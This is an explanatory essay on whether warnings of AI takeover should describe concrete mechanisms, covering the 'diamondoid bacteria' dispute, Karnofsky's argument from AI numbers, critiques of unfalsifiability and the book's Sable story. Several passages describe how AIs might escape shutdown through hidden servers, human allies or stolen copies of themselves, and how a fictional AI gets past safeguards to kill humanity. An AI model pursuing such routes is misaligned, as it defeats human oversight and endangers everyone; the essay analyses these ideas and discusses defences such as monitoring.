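# Whether to describe how an AI takeover would happen: concrete scenarios and abstract arguments

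## The "diamondoid bacteria" example and the dispute over it

AI takeover means AI systems gaining control of the world against human wishes, whether or not they kill anyone. Much of the writing on it concerns superintelligence, an AI much better than the best humans at nearly every intellectual task. Nobody has built one, so people who hear warnings of a takeover reasonably ask how a computer program would carry one out.

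Some people answer the question of how an AI would take over with a concrete scenario, which names the steps and technologies involved. Others give a mechanism-agnostic argument, which holds that AI could win a conflict with humanity without relying on any particular method. Holden Karnofsky, for example, argues from the sheer number of AI systems. Critics can check a named technology, and if it looks unworkable, they may dismiss the warning too. An argument that names no technology can sound empty or unfalsifiable. The long dispute over Eliezer Yudkowsky's phrase "diamondoid bacteria" is the clearest example of the trouble with naming a technology.

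### What the example does in "AGI Ruin"

The phrase is based on molecular nanotechnology, a proposed technology in which machines would build objects, including copies of themselves, molecule by molecule. The engineer Eric Drexler popularised the idea in the 1980s. *Risks from atomically precise manufacturing*, by the charity evaluator GiveWell, reports the mature version he later described to GiveWell, in which programmable "nanofactories", desktop-sized or larger, would work from abundant elements such as carbon, oxygen, nitrogen and silicon. Drexler did not claim that they could make every possible object. Self-copying is the property that matters for takeover, because a machine that can copy itself from air and sunlight needs no supply chain, and the number of machines can double with every round.

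Yudkowsky, a co-founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, used the idea in "AGI Ruin: A List of Lethalities", a long June 2022 post on why he expects artificial general intelligence to kill everyone. He argues in the second item that a sufficiently capable AI with a moderately good channel to the outside world could become overwhelmingly powerful and independent of human infrastructure without much difficulty. His example is nanotechnology. The AI goes online and gets an unwitting human to assemble a crude first factory from biological parts. That factory builds better machines, which build the "diamondoid bacteria", microscopic devices that copy themselves, spread through the atmosphere and kill everyone at the same moment.

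Yudkowsky meant this as a lower bound on what a superintelligence could do, not as a prediction of what it would do. He reasoned that humans can already tell from published engineering analysis that such machines are physically possible, and that a superintelligence would see at least as much and probably something better, so the real danger is at least as bad as the example. This argument still holds if the AI does something else entirely, but the example no longer sets a minimum if nobody could build the machines, or could not build them in the time the story allows.

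The list also includes other routes. In its third item, Yudkowsky counts an AI as dangerous if it could build something smarter than itself on hacked computers or manipulate people well enough through any two-way channel.

Yudkowsky described the scenario about ten years before the dispute, before the phrase "diamondoid bacteria" was in use. In that version, a superintelligence does not bother with money, learns to predict how proteins fold, and builds successive stages of molecular machinery until it reaches "diamondoid molecular nanotechnology". He added that what came after that hardly mattered from a human point of view. In "AGI Ruin" he recalled that critics used to object to the protein step, asking how even a superintelligence could manage it without planet-sized computers. He said this objection became less common after AlphaFold 2, the DeepMind system that predicts the shapes of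 proteins.

He had a point. The critics had chosen a step that looked out of reach, and an AI far short of superintelligence then accomplished it. But predicting a protein's shape is very far from the later steps, which require building a machine that gathers its own energy and materials and copies itself.

### titotal's examination

In *"Diamondoid bacteria" nanobots* (September 2023), a computational physicist who writes under the name titotal found no match for the phrase "diamondoid bacteria" in Google Scholar. titotal traced its first appearance online to a tweet by Yudkowsky of 15 September 2021. "Diamondoid" by itself is an established word with two meanings. Chemists use it for a family of cage-shaped hydrocarbons, of which adamantane is the simplest. Nanotechnology advocates use it for any very stiff, strongly bonded material, including sapphire.

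There was a real research programme behind the word "diamondoid". Diamondoid mechanosynthesis is the attempt to press molecules into place one at a time with a mechanical tip, rather than letting them collide at random in a liquid or gas as in ordinary chemistry. The Nanofactory Collaboration, whose main figures were Robert Freitas and Ralph Merkle, took this up in the early 2000s. Its members hoped to have working prototypes, programmable assembly and mass parallel assembly by 2023, and commercial nanofactories by 2030.

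Almost everyone in the group worked on theory, and titotal went through one of the papers to show how difficult the work is. The paper studies how to carry two carbon atoms on a tip, place them on a diamond surface, and pull the tip away. At this scale, a tip can hold the atoms only by bonding to them. titotal compared the job to laying bricks by gluing your hand to the brick, gluing the brick to the wall, and then ripping your hand free. According to the calculations, the two atoms would readily bond to the surface but would tend to come away with the tip, because that outcome has lower energy. In simulation, a germanium tip failed to leave the atoms behind four times out of five, and a silicon tip failed every time. Two tips that met could also fuse and become useless. A later paper reported reliable placement with germanium, which titotal found hard to believe, while admitting to not knowing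 the simulation method well enough to judge.

Philip Moriarty's team at the University of Nottingham was the only experimental group to join the project. Moriarty, who had previously criticised Drexler's proposals, began work on diamond in 2008 and abandoned it after ten months with only a few poorly resolved images of the surface. Without a good image, an experimenter cannot tell whether an atom has landed in the right place. The team switched to silicon and made a mechanically operated molecular switch, which was a respectable result but did not bring a factory any closer. The programme gradually ended in the early 2010s.

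When titotal asked Moriarty about Yudkowsky's scenario, Moriarty replied that "we are a long, long, loooong way" from it. Nobody had yet used such tips to build even a rudimentary three-dimensional structure. titotal estimated that the technology would take at least 60 years at the current rate of research, if it happens at all, and also cited a 1999 forecast in which Yudkowsky expected it by 2010.

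This is good evidence of where human research stood, because it includes a named programme, its published calculations, and the experimenter's own explanation of what went wrong. But the estimate is based on the current rate of research. titotal did discuss AI speeding up the work, though mostly over the next decade or so and assuming no intelligence explosion, in which AI rapidly improves AI. Yudkowsky's example depends on far more advanced AI, which the post covered only briefly. titotal's argument there, offered as a guess about two speculative technologies at once, was that slow simulations and human-paced laboratory work would hold back even such a system.

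### What a million superintelligences could do

Daniel Kokotajlo, an AI forecaster, addressed that case in the comments on the day the post appeared. He granted that ordinary human science would probably not produce such machines in our lifetimes, but asked whether a million superintelligences could do it in a few years, since he thought that was the situation people would face.

He then gave about an 80% chance that a self-copying diamondoid nanofactory is possible in principle, and 95% if it can be made of any material. In practice, he made what he called a wild guess of about 50% that some very powerful nanofactory-like thing would appear, and about 5% that it would be made of diamondoid. He reasoned that the theoretically best material probably takes far more effort to master than one that is good enough.

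titotal put the diamondoid version at somewhere between 0 and 10% even in principle, because a single unworkable step would sink the whole process. On other materials the two were close. titotal thought it more than 95% likely that something self-replicating and more impressive than bacteria is possible, with no idea how much more impressive. Where they parted was over speed. An AI trying to build nanotechnology in secret, titotal argued, would run short of experiments long before it ran short of ideas. If it relied on people in a laboratory, the work would go at human pace. If it wanted to do without them, it would need an automated laboratory, and building that would itself take people and probably more than a few years.

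Kokotajlo replied that humans working under an AI's direction need not go at a human pace, because they would serve only as its hands. He thought a specialised automated laboratory might take less than a year, or perhaps a couple of years, but not more than a few. He was assuming a million superintelligences "with an obedient human nation of servants", and had never said they would work in secret. titotal doubted that a million such systems would exist by 2030 or would cooperate if they did, and thought somebody in the obedient nation would surely alert the rest of the world. titotal also asked why an AI with that much control over people would need nanotechnology.

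That last question is fair, because the AI in "AGI Ruin" starts with an internet connection and one unwitting helper, while Kokotajlo's already has a country. His version makes the engineering more believable by assuming that much of the takeover has already happened, so it gives less support to the claim that an AI could go from very little to total control without anyone noticing.

Kokotajlo said that he had made up his percentages and that, as far as he could tell, titotal had done the same. The numbers are useful mainly for showing that the disagreement is about how much physical experiment the job requires and how far thinking can replace it. One commenter on the forum LessWrong tried to isolate this question by asking whether a team of humans would succeed if they had a billion years to think, but no more computing power than the AI would have and almost no interesting experiments.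 The commenter guessed perhaps 40%, but added that it might not matter much, since weaker AIs would have made humanity obsolete before any extremely powerful one arrived.

The post led Jessica Wen, who had studied materials science, to expect that some other takeover scenarios would also fail on engineering grounds, and she asked for similar breakdowns of them. Kokotajlo welcomed the breakdowns but rejected the inference. He considered the failure of one amateur's first guess at a method very weak evidence about what superintelligences could achieve. He argued that people in the nineteenth century could have predicted heavier-than-air flight without being able to say how anyone would manage it. This defends the general claim well enough, but if the guess's failure is such weak evidence against that claim, its plausibility could not have been much evidence for it either.

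### The search for a better example

Yudkowsky wrote in the thread in November 2023 that he had mostly switched to saying "covalently bonded" bacteria, because "diamondoid" made people worry that nobody knows how to assemble diamond lattices mechanically.

titotal thought the new term significantly worse. A covalent bond is one in which atoms share electrons, and it is the commonest kind in organic chemistry. Every living bacterium is full of them, so the label does not distinguish the proposed machines from the ordinary germ, and a reader who tries to look the subject up will find nothing. Strong bonds can also be a handicap, as the trouble with the carbon-carrying tip had shown. Kokotajlo asked whether "some sort of super-powerful nanofactory-like thing" would do. titotal said that this would be vastly preferable, since it would convey what Yudkowsky believes without borrowing a scientific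 term that misleads.

Yudkowsky reasoned that a material fails at its weakest link, that proteins stay folded largely because of weak forces, and that machinery without those weak links should therefore be possible. A protein engineer who joined the later discussion said his comparison of proteins to spaghetti stuck together by static cling was factually wrong but still a pretty good analogy. Yudkowsky withdrew one of his formulations, to which wood is a counterexample. titotal objected to the effect on an audience, arguing that a chemist who hears of "covalently bonded equivalents of biology" stops listening while people who cannot spot the mistake stay, so a movement that recruits this way ends up with the wrong members. The worry is plausible, though titotal had no data on who had stopped listening.

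Changing the material also has a drawback. A commenter called Muireall pointed out that much of diamondoid's purported advantage was its stiffness, because stiff parts could work with atomic precision every time. Softer materials bring the design back towards biology, where each step succeeds only with some probability and the system needs extensive machinery for repair and recycling.

Others wanted to drop nanotechnology altogether. In a LessWrong discussion, one participant suggested that Yudkowsky talk about pandemics instead, since a rapid series of engineered diseases would make the point without going far beyond existing biology. Yudkowsky refused. He argued that a pandemic could kill a great many people, but that those people keep the AI's computers running. An AI would therefore need its own means of manufacture before it made sense to kill them, and in his argument nanotechnology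 provides it. He also worried that listeners would think of film plots in which humanity beats the disease and hunts down the machine.

Another participant had tried a version that avoids this problem, in which the AI spares a small, coerced workforce to maintain its hardware and build it a new industrial base while everyone else dies. Listeners who balked at nanotechnology seemed to find this story more convincing and less like science fiction. This is very weak evidence, since it rests on an advocate's impression of his or her own conversations with, by the participant's own count, fewer than ten such listeners. But the story does answer Yudkowsky's objection, because it explains who would keep the machines running without relying on exotic technology.

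### Replaceable details and essential steps

A part of a scenario is essential if the wider argument fails without it. Every other part is a replaceable detail. One can test a part by removing it, or replacing it with something of the same general kind, and checking whether the conclusion still follows. An objection to a replaceable detail is a nitpick, even if it is correct.

By this test the word "diamondoid" is a detail. On Kokotajlo's numbers, he could give the diamondoid version a 5% probability and his case would be only slightly weaker. Nanotechnology as a whole is also a detail, provided that something else can free the AI from dependence on human labour. On that point, Yudkowsky was right to reject the pandemic as a direct substitute. The objection that no AI could run mines, power stations and chip factories without people challenges the argument itself, whereas the objection that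 nobody can image a diamond surface properly challenges only the illustration.

An AI that took control of the world could keep human workers alive to serve it, but one that drove humanity extinct would have to be self-sufficient. In *How Long Until AI Doesn't Need Humans?*, published in Asterisk magazine, Ajeya Cotra of the AI evaluation group METR and the journalist Timothy B. Lee debate when AI might reach that point. Cotra defines self-sufficient AI as systems that could go on maintaining and expanding themselves if every human died, and treats this as a requirement for AI to cause human extinction. She thinks such systems are more likely than not within ten years. Lee gives them less than a 10% chance within twenty years, with a median of fifty years and a 10 to 20% chance of never. He points to robot hands that lack a human's touch, machines that break down too often, and the unwritten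 know-how of the people who run chip factories. Neither of their main arguments depends on nanotechnology, though Cotra leaves open a second path in which superintelligent systems direct laboratory research towards tiny self-copying machines.

The LessWrong post *If Drexler Is Wrong, He May as Well Be Right* argues that other technologies might substitute for Drexler's machines if those are impossible. The substitutes could be engineered organisms that build large machinery or, failing those, ordinary robotic factories that make more robotic factories. The post cites Carl Feynman's estimate that such factories could double in number about every five weeks. A commenter who looked at today's machine shops estimated that one round of copying would take about five years, not counting the electronics and other parts that a machine shop cannot make.

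The argument for eventual self-sufficiency still holds with slower replacements, but people can see a robotic factory going up. Another commenter there noted that if AIs have to build mines, factories and ships, humanity might get two or three chances to make them safe, provided it used those chances. The same commenter was glad that Yudkowsky and Nate Soares's 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, which tells the story of an AI named Sable, had dropped exotic nanotechnology as a primary threat.

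The version in which everybody falls dead without warning therefore depends on speed and secrecy, which are its least supported parts. Critics on LessWrong have made this objection, and one wrote that the possibility of building new computing hardware quickly, without supply chains or long and expensive experiments, "is exactly the assertion people are asking for evidence of". The lower-bound example assumes the quick route, so it provides no evidence for it. titotal's history shows that practical obstacles arose at the very first operation, and that the theorists had not foreseen the one that stopped the experiment. But it covers only a few underfunded human teams over roughly a decade, so it does not refute the claim.

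Some evidence on AI self-sufficiency could be gathered today. Cotra guesses that the current population of AIs depends on the work of tens of millions of people. She would like someone to map the whole supply chain from mines to data centres, count how many of those people could disappear without affecting the AIs, and track that number from year to year. She adds that once the AIs need only thousands or hundreds of people, a small group of coerced workers or willing defectors could be enough to sustain them.

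## The case for leaving the mechanism open

Holden Karnofsky, who co-founded GiveWell and the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, avoids the dispute over nanotechnology by arguing from the number of AI systems rather than from what they might invent. He makes this argument in *AI Could Defeat All Of Us Combined*, a 2022 post on his blog, Cold Takes. By "defeat" he means that AIs could kill, enslave or forcibly contain everyone.

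### Karnofsky's argument from numbers

Karnofsky begins by asking readers to suppose that people, "for some weird reason", keep building AI systems that work together to overthrow humanity, and to consider only whether the systems would win. He addresses ability before motive because very few things could end civilisation even if they tried. He argues that anyone who accepts that AI would be one of them should be worried before hearing any theory of why it would try.

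Next he drops the assumption of superintelligence. He summarizes the philosopher Nick Bostrom's picture of an AI with "cognitive superpowers", which plans and invents better than everyone else, and expects this picture to convince many readers. But his own argument needs only a system that can do anything a person could do while working remotely from a computer.

The danger comes from how many copies there could be. Training an AI takes far more computing power than running one copy of it, so whoever has the hardware to train the first human-level system can also run a great many copies. Drawing on Ajeya Cotra's "biological anchors" report, Karnofsky assumed that training would take 10³⁰ arithmetical operations and that each running copy would need 10¹⁴ operations per second. The computing power used for training would therefore provide 10¹⁶ seconds, or roughly 300 million years, of running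 time, enough to run several hundred million copies for about a year each. Karnofsky put the world's working-age population at about 5 billion, so the copies would amount to 5–10% of it, and to more than a hundred times the personnel of the US armed forces. He expected the number to grow, because the copies could earn money to rent more hardware and find ways to run more of themselves on existing hardware.

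Karnofsky assumed these inputs in 2022. He placed the first such system around 2036, which he considered on the early side. He assumed that running each copy would take about a tenth of the computing power in the report's central estimate, and that training would use about ten times the computing power the report expected to be available in 2036. He noted that the report's central assumptions would give a larger population at a later date. But the population depends on the ratio of training compute to running compute, so it could also be much smaller. If a developer trained the system with a thousandth of the computing power and each copy took the same amount to run, the first year's population would be about 300,000, closer to the staff of one very large company. The argument would then depend on how fast the population grew.

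Karnofsky does not appear to have published a new count since, though he has repeated the argument. In *Holden Karnofsky on how AIs might take over* (Wiblin and Harris, 2023), he says that one can make the entire case for extreme concern while assuming that AI never becomes smarter than a human. He thought the argument from numbers let people skip the debate about what superintelligence could do, which can go on endlessly.

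Karnofsky also imagines a fast-growing population of highly skilled humans, about as large as Earth's, living on another planet and trying to bring down civilisation here using only the internet. He thinks people on Earth should worry about that, and so should worry about a similar number of AIs without bodies. This is a good answer to the objection that software cannot hurt anyone because it has no hands. But the comparison leaves out the most obvious advantage humans would have at the start, which is that AIs would run on servers that people own and could unplug. Karnofsky therefore needs to address shutdown separately.

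### How the AIs might avoid shutdown

Karnofsky gives that answer in an appendix, which makes the post less abstract than a summary of it suggests. In the first of the appendix's two scenarios, businesses use AIs throughout the economy because it is profitable, and the AIs mostly behave well while their numbers and responsibilities grow. Humans could still attack or switch off the sites that hold most of the servers, so the AIs would need what he calls an "AI headquarters", a place where they can operate without interference. He suggests they might get one through human allies, by hiding their activity on a company's machines, or by using equipment that people had already put under their control.

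In the second scenario, humans choose to run only a few human-level AIs. Karnofsky describes this world in the researcher Carl Shulman's words, "dry tinder everywhere, waiting for sparks". A single escaped AI could multiply if it managed to rent or break into some of the plentiful computing power.

Karnofsky calls all this speculative and offers it as "examples of how this might work". His argument doesn't depend on any one example. If security experts showed that AIs could not hide on company servers, he could point to human allies instead. But the AIs must have some way to escape shutdown, or somebody could switch off all several hundred million copies. For this step, the Cold Takes post relies mostly on Karnofsky's judgement that such a large population would probably find a way.

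He has since changed his view of one of his examples. In 2022 he mentioned biological weapons among the things that such AIs might develop. By July 2025 he had joined the AI company Anthropic, and in the 80,000 Hours podcast interview *Holden Karnofsky on dozens of opportunities to make AI safer* he called them one of an AI's worst options, because an attack would alarm everyone without putting the AI in charge. He could drop the example without weakening his general argument, which did not depend on it. He also said that "everyone's just making stuff up here" about takeover stories, including his own.

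In the same interview, Karnofsky guessed that many of the AIs' obstacles would lie in coordinating with each other, for instance across different companies. This matters more, because the 2022 post assumes that they will coordinate. There he answers people who expect rival AIs to keep one another in check by arguing that only the total number and resources of AIs and humans count, which is true only if the AIs act together. In 2025 he still thought humans would be in deep trouble if almost all AIs were trying to take over, even for different reasons. But a reader could accept all his arithmetic and still reject his conclusion by doubting that the AIs would coordinate.

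### Predicting the outcome without the path

Karnofsky's confidence that the AIs would find some way rests on the principle that one can sometimes predict how a process will end without being able to predict its steps. Yudkowsky explained this with chess in *Belief in Intelligence*, an essay on the site Read the Sequences. He did not know what moves Garry Kasparov would make, and would guess the same next move for Kasparov as for a lesser grandmaster. His belief that Kasparov is the better player is a prediction about how the game will end, so a draw or a loss would count against it. Similarly, a visitor whose friend is driving them to the airport in an unfamiliar city cannot predict each turn, but can be confident that the car will get there.

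Yudkowsky acknowledges that the prediction requires some knowledge. The visitor has to know that the friend wants to reach the airport, can plan a route and knows the city. People do not know the equivalent facts about a future AI. Matthew Barnett, now at the AI company Mechanize, raised this problem on LessWrong, asking why anyone should picture a contest in which one side's gain is the other's loss, why all humans would be on one side and all AIs on the other, and what would count as winning. Karnofsky assumes answers to these questions when he supposes that the AIs share an aim and cooperate. That is reasonable in an argument about whether AIs could take over, but it means that the chess analogy cannot show that a takeover is likely.

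The chess analogy also depends on the starting position. Robert Miles, who makes videos about AI safety, compared humanity fighting a superior AI to an amateur playing a grandmaster, and argued that there was no point in detailing a fight we could not expect to win. In *When do "brains beat brawn" in Chess?*, titotal tested the analogy by playing Stockfish, a chess program far stronger than any human. Based on the two players' ratings, titotal had about one chance in 1.3 million of winning an even game. When Stockfish started without its queen, titotal won nine games out of ten.

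The other handicaps had less effect. titotal won about half the games when Stockfish lacked two bishops, but needed about fifty games to win once when Stockfish lacked a rook, even though a rook is usually counted as worth only slightly less than two bishops. titotal attributed the difference to the rook sitting in the corner until late in the game, by which time Stockfish had usually worn away the advantage.

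So greater skill does not guarantee a win from every position, and an advantage in resources helps only if a player can use it in time. titotal acknowledged that secrets, inventions and betrayals favour the cleverer side in the real world, but thought that humans who caught a rogue AI early might have an overwhelming advantage in resources. One reader replied that an AI would not reveal itself while it was weak. The experiment is a weaker objection to Karnofsky's argument than to Miles's, because Karnofsky expects the AIs to have an advantage in numbers as well as skill. But humans own the hardware at the start, and the AIs would have to get control of it before humans used that advantage against them.

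### Required steps and alternative routes

Yudkowsky and Soares apply the principle to their own story of an AI takeover on their book's website. In *One Extinction Scenario*, they write that each choice in a plot may look plausible, but a few such choices are enough to make that particular path very unlikely. The outcome can still be "more predictable than the pathway", because many paths lead to it.

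An outcome with many unlikely routes to it can be more likely than a single scenario made up of likely steps. Suppose a scenario needs ten independent steps, each with a 90% chance of success. The chance that all ten succeed is 0.9¹⁰, or about 35%. If there are instead ten independent routes to the same outcome, each with a 10% chance of success, the chance that all ten fail is also 0.9¹⁰, so the chance that at least one succeeds is about 65%.

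Both figures change a great deal if the parts have a common cause. Suppose there is a one-in-five chance that human defences are weak, in which case each route has an even chance of working, and that otherwise no route works. Each route still has a 10% chance overall, but the chance that at least one works falls to about 20%, because there is a four-in-five chance that they all fail. For the steps, suppose there is a four-in-five chance that the AI is capable enough to be certain of completing every step, and that otherwise each step has an even chance of success. Each step still has a 90% chance overall, but the chance of completing all ten rises to about 80%.

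| How the parts are related | Ten required steps at 90% each | Ten alternative routes at 10% each |
|---|---|---|
| Independent | 35% | 65% |
| Common cause, as in the examples above | 80% | 20% |
| All succeed or all fail together | 90% | 10% |

Critics who multiply the probabilities of the steps in a takeover story as if the steps were independent will therefore usually make the story look too unlikely. Yudkowsky made this complaint in *The multiple stage fallacy* about the forecaster Nate Silver, who had listed six stages that Donald Trump needed to pass to win the Republican nomination and given each a 50% chance, which comes to less than 2% overall. After Trump had passed four stages, his chance would have been 25% by the same method, but it was 74% on prediction markets. Multiplying is valid if the probability of each step assumes that the earlier steps succeeded, but people find it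 hard to imagine how different the world would look by then. They also dislike giving extreme probabilities, and someone who never goes above 80% for any step will give a ten-step story at most about an 11% chance, however strong the evidence.

People who warn of takeover can make the opposite mistake by listing many routes and treating each as an independent chance of takeover. Karnofsky's examples are far from independent. Nearly all of them require AIs to cooperate without being caught, so good monitoring might block most of them at once. The 65% figure can't be used to estimate the probability of a takeover, and the arithmetic supports only the weaker claim that refuting one route doesn't refute the others.

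### General and specific arguments

The alignment researcher Paul Christiano wrote *What Failure Looks Like*, one of the better-known concrete accounts of how AI could lead to catastrophe. Asked why there were so few, he guessed that people avoid concrete stories because anything concrete is almost certainly wrong, and so they write vaguer ones that may describe reality better. A detailed story also takes a long time to write, and someone with the right background will still see that part of it is wrong. Christiano thought this demoralising, especially for a writer who expects others to use the mistake against the wider view. He was also unsure what to do with such a story, though he thought it might be useful to sceptics.

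Only the first of these reasons has much to do with whether vaguer arguments are more accurate. The others explain why a writer would rather not write a detailed story, even if it were worth having.

A post on the Effective Altruism Forum drew a related distinction between general and specific arguments for prioritizing AI. A general argument might claim only that AI could transform the world this century and that shaping it is therefore one of the best ways to influence the long-term future. A specific argument adds a particular scenario, such as Christiano's, and claims that it is plausible. According to the post, critics sometimes treat experts' disagreement about the scenarios as refuting the whole case, when it counts only against the specific version.

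A commenter agreed that the general argument was more likely to be correct, but objected that people can learn very little from it about what to do. Someone who knows only that human activity is damaging the climate would not know to cut greenhouse gases. The commenter also imagined a listener who accepts that AI will be hugely important, worries about its military use, and is then told to work on training AI from human feedback without having heard an argument for that work. The author accepted that people convinced by a specific argument should work on the problem it describes, and wanted the general argument mainly for those not yet convinced that AI deserved attention.

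Karnofsky's post falls between a concrete scenario and an abstract argument. It describes the danger as a large population of AIs acting together against humans, but leaves open how they would win. That is enough detail to suggest some precautions, such as watching for coordination between AIs and keeping the ability to shut them down.

### The objection that the argument cannot be tested

titotal, whose attack on "diamondoid bacteria" helped to discredit one concrete scenario, was no happier with the alternative. After a public debate on whether AI threatens human existence, a commentator suggested that spelling out a takeover scenario can backfire, since people will pick at its flaws. titotal asked what advocates could offer instead, other than faith that a clever enough AI would manage it somehow, and said that this sounded very unconvincing. The complaint has force. A speaker who answers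 every objection to a method by saying that a cleverer being would use another one has stopped giving reasons, and the same reply could defend almost any claim about a sufficiently clever enemy.

The commentator replied with a version close to Karnofsky's: AI companies are trying to build systems that can do everything humans do, nobody has a good way to tell whether those systems mean well, and there may eventually be billions or trillions of them, many with robot bodies. titotal called this the most convincing form of the argument but did not accept it as a case for extinction, doubting that people could reach billions of AIs without first making them at least safe enough not to wipe out humanity. The two now disagreed about what people will learn as the number of AIs grows. Observers can follow that as it happens, unlike a claim about an unspecified brilliant plan.

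Barnett, Erdil and Besiroglu (2025) made a broader version of the objection in *Unfalsifiable stories of doom*, a reply to Yudkowsky and Soares's book. They argue that a theory about how training shapes AI should make some testable predictions about current systems, and that a theory covering only future superintelligence is "functionally unfalsifiable". They agree that it would be unreasonable to demand proof that a hostile superintelligence already exists. They also accuse Yudkowsky and Soares of failing to foresee today's fairly cooperative language models and then maintaining that their theory had always allowed for them.

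They mainly dispute the claim that AIs will have alien motives. They compare it to suspecting that a colleague who brings in home-made cookies plans to poison the office. Friendly behaviour is logically compatible with a murderous plan, but without specific evidence of one the suspicion is implausible. This objection doesn't affect Karnofsky's claim about ability, because he sets motive aside. But even if his argument succeeds completely, it shows only that AIs could defeat humanity if they tried, and somebody would still have to provide evidence that they might try.

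Barnett and colleagues make one argument about ability, in reply to Yudkowsky and Soares, who hold that engineers must get alignment right before AI becomes powerful enough to kill everyone, because there will be no second chance. Barnett and colleagues answer that there is a long stretch between being powerless and being able to take over the world. Microsoft, for example, would be hard to shut down but could not conquer the planet. They argue that AIs will pass through that stretch too, and that people will be able to see problems and correct them. One LessWrong commenter answered that getting better at aligning weak models does not remove the one critical try. That is right, since at some point people will first rely on a system they could not stop, but it does not show that the earlier practice will be useless. How much practice people get depends on how fast AI improves. Wiblin and Harris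 record Karnofsky saying that he would not be very worried if AI took decades to pass from slightly below human ability to slightly above it, but that he pictured months or years instead.

Others have disputed the standard itself. One participant in a LessWrong thread argued that a theory is testable only relative to a rival. In this argument, people who predicted powerful AI and doom were making a risky forecast against those who thought powerful AI would not arrive. But no observation before the end could distinguish their view from that of someone who expects the same AI and a good outcome, so the charge of unfalsifiability applies equally to both. Another participant replied that the usual meaning of "falsifiable" is not symmetrical in this way. The reply cited an early blog post by Yudkowsky's institute, which predicted that an AI could earn money or be charismatic. These predictions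 had held up well, the participant said, but an AI that earned nothing or lacked charisma could not have refuted them, because they concerned only what some AI could do.

Karnofsky's central claim, that a large enough population of AIs could win, has the same form. Nobody can test it safely, but it depends on several things that people can check beforehand, including how many copies the training hardware can run, how well separate AIs cooperate when nobody has told them to, and whether operators can still shut them down. One commenter pointed out that an astronomer who predicts that an asteroid will hit the Earth can also say where it should appear next month. It is reasonable to expect similar predictions from people who predict a takeover. Karnofsky's 2022 post gives a number for how many copies could run, but little that could be checked about cooperation or shutdown. That is enough to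 justify taking the possibility seriously, but not being confident that the AIs would win.

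## The case for telling a specific story

Andrew Critch, an AI researcher at Berkeley, and Jacob Tsimerman, a mathematician at the University of Toronto, observe that hundreds of scientists and AI developers have warned of human extinction from AI, and that many people still respond "But how?" They wrote the stories in *A Taxonomy of Omnicidal Futures Involving Artificial Intelligence* (2025) mainly to answer that question in policy debates. They also had a social reason. The first person to mention such a scenario can seem eccentric even if everyone privately thinks it makes sense, and people need to know that others take the danger seriously before they can act together to prevent it.

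### Sorting the stories and finding the defences

Critch and Tsimerman write about omnicide, the killing of all or almost all humans. Their subject overlaps with AI takeover but also includes cases in which people do the killing with AI's help. They divide omnicides into those nobody intended and those intended by a state, an institution, an individual or an AI. Every possible case fits at least one of these five categories, and they put a case that fits several into whichever comes first in that order.

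Each category has one story. In the unintentional one, machines gradually take over work and politics until people no longer have the money or votes to protect their own food supply, a result nobody wanted. Only the last story involves an AI that itself intends to kill.

Finding one of the stories far-fetched does not rule out its category. But the list is complete only because its categories are defined to cover everything, so its completeness is not evidence of how likely any of them is. Critch and Tsimerman say that each category calls for different preventive measures. They leave these measures out because they think choosing who should hold the power to prevent omnicide is a political decision.

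A post on the Effective Altruism Forum puts more emphasis on prevention. Its author, frustrated at hearing that the "how" does not matter, argued that even a very intelligent system has to deal with practical obstacles in the physical world. In the author's view, some ways of killing everyone must be easier than others, so people who worry about extinction should look for the easiest and try to block them. The author compared four published takeover stories and found endings ranging from starvation to war, but granted that such endings are probably not meant to be realistic.

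In *The Case for AI Doom Rests on Three Unsettled Questions* (2025), a review of Yudkowsky and Soares's book, Jakub Kraus treats each obstacle that the AI overcomes in the book's story as a place to strengthen defences. Researchers could take warning signs more seriously, companies could make their models harder to steal, and biological laboratories could tighten their security. Kraus also suggests using cheap language models to monitor what more powerful systems write and remember.

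Some of these defences work against more plans than others. Laboratory security blocks one kind of route, and an AI might choose another. Monitoring and protection against theft would hinder almost any plan that requires an AI to work unobserved. A reader has to compare several stories to see which defences apply widely.

### The Sable story

Yudkowsky and Soares tried to write a specific story whose details would not matter. Three chapters of *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* follow Sable, an AI built by a fictional company called Galvanic. Sable gets past its safeguards, steals a copy of itself, runs it where nobody is watching and causes a pandemic. It then improves itself into a superintelligence and builds microscopic self-copying factories. The story still includes nanotechnology, but only after Sable has done a great deal of damage without it.

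In *Why did you pick this setup?*, on the book's website, they say they chose the setup because it was "plausible and easy to write", and set it close to the present because a later date would have required more invented technology. They meant the story to tie together the abstract arguments in the book's first part, and they say some people find the danger more real when they can imagine one particular path to it. They tried to show that Sable has many options and that the plot follows an arbitrary one.

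They also say that every detail is another chance for the story to be wrong. They expect the true future to be full of odd events that would look absurd in fiction, much as a person in 1925 would have struggled to believe a description of social media and obesity. They therefore call their story "more plausible, and thus less realistic", which means that a reader should not treat its plausibility as evidence that events will go that way.

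Yudkowsky and Soares think that ten or a hundred stories with the same ending would be more convincing than one, but they had no room for them, so they sketch three other openings. In one, a breakthrough gives AIs better memory or faster learning. In another, progress stalls for years before somebody finds a better method. In the third, there is no breakthrough, and AI spreads slowly through the economy until the systems could push humanity aside if they worked together.

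A hundred stories by the same two people would share the same assumptions about what AIs want and how well people can control them, so they would be far from independent evidence. As a partial answer, Yudkowsky and Soares invite unconvinced readers to write an equally detailed story in which everything goes well. In their experience, such stories make the AI unrealistically easy to align or unrealistically powerless. The exercise is useful, but only someone who already accepts the arguments in the first part of the book would call those assumptions unrealistic. Yudkowsky and Soares acknowledge that these arguments, not the story, "ultimately carry the case".

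### What the reviewers objected to

*If someone builds it, will everyone die?*, a review in The Argument, found the story useful for people who doubt that a superintelligence could defeat humanity. It recommends the book to them because Yudkowsky and Soares show in detail that the smartest party has many ways to win. The reviewer had never doubted this, and compared humans planning to contain a superintelligence to five-year-olds planning a raid on the cookies. The reviewer complained that the book hardly defends two premises: that nobody can build a superintelligence without also giving it long-term goals, and that waiting for more warning signs makes no sense.

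Transformer's *Book Review* praised the explanation of why nobody can predict a superintelligence's method, the part of the case that doesn't depend on a specific mechanism. It criticized the prose and called for a better reason why an AI with different goals would necessarily exterminate people.

James Ball (2025), in *The end is nigh*, was much harsher and described the book as partly "third-rate sci-fi". His substantial objection was that the book skips the route from today's AI to a far more advanced one and never shows why safeguards must fail.

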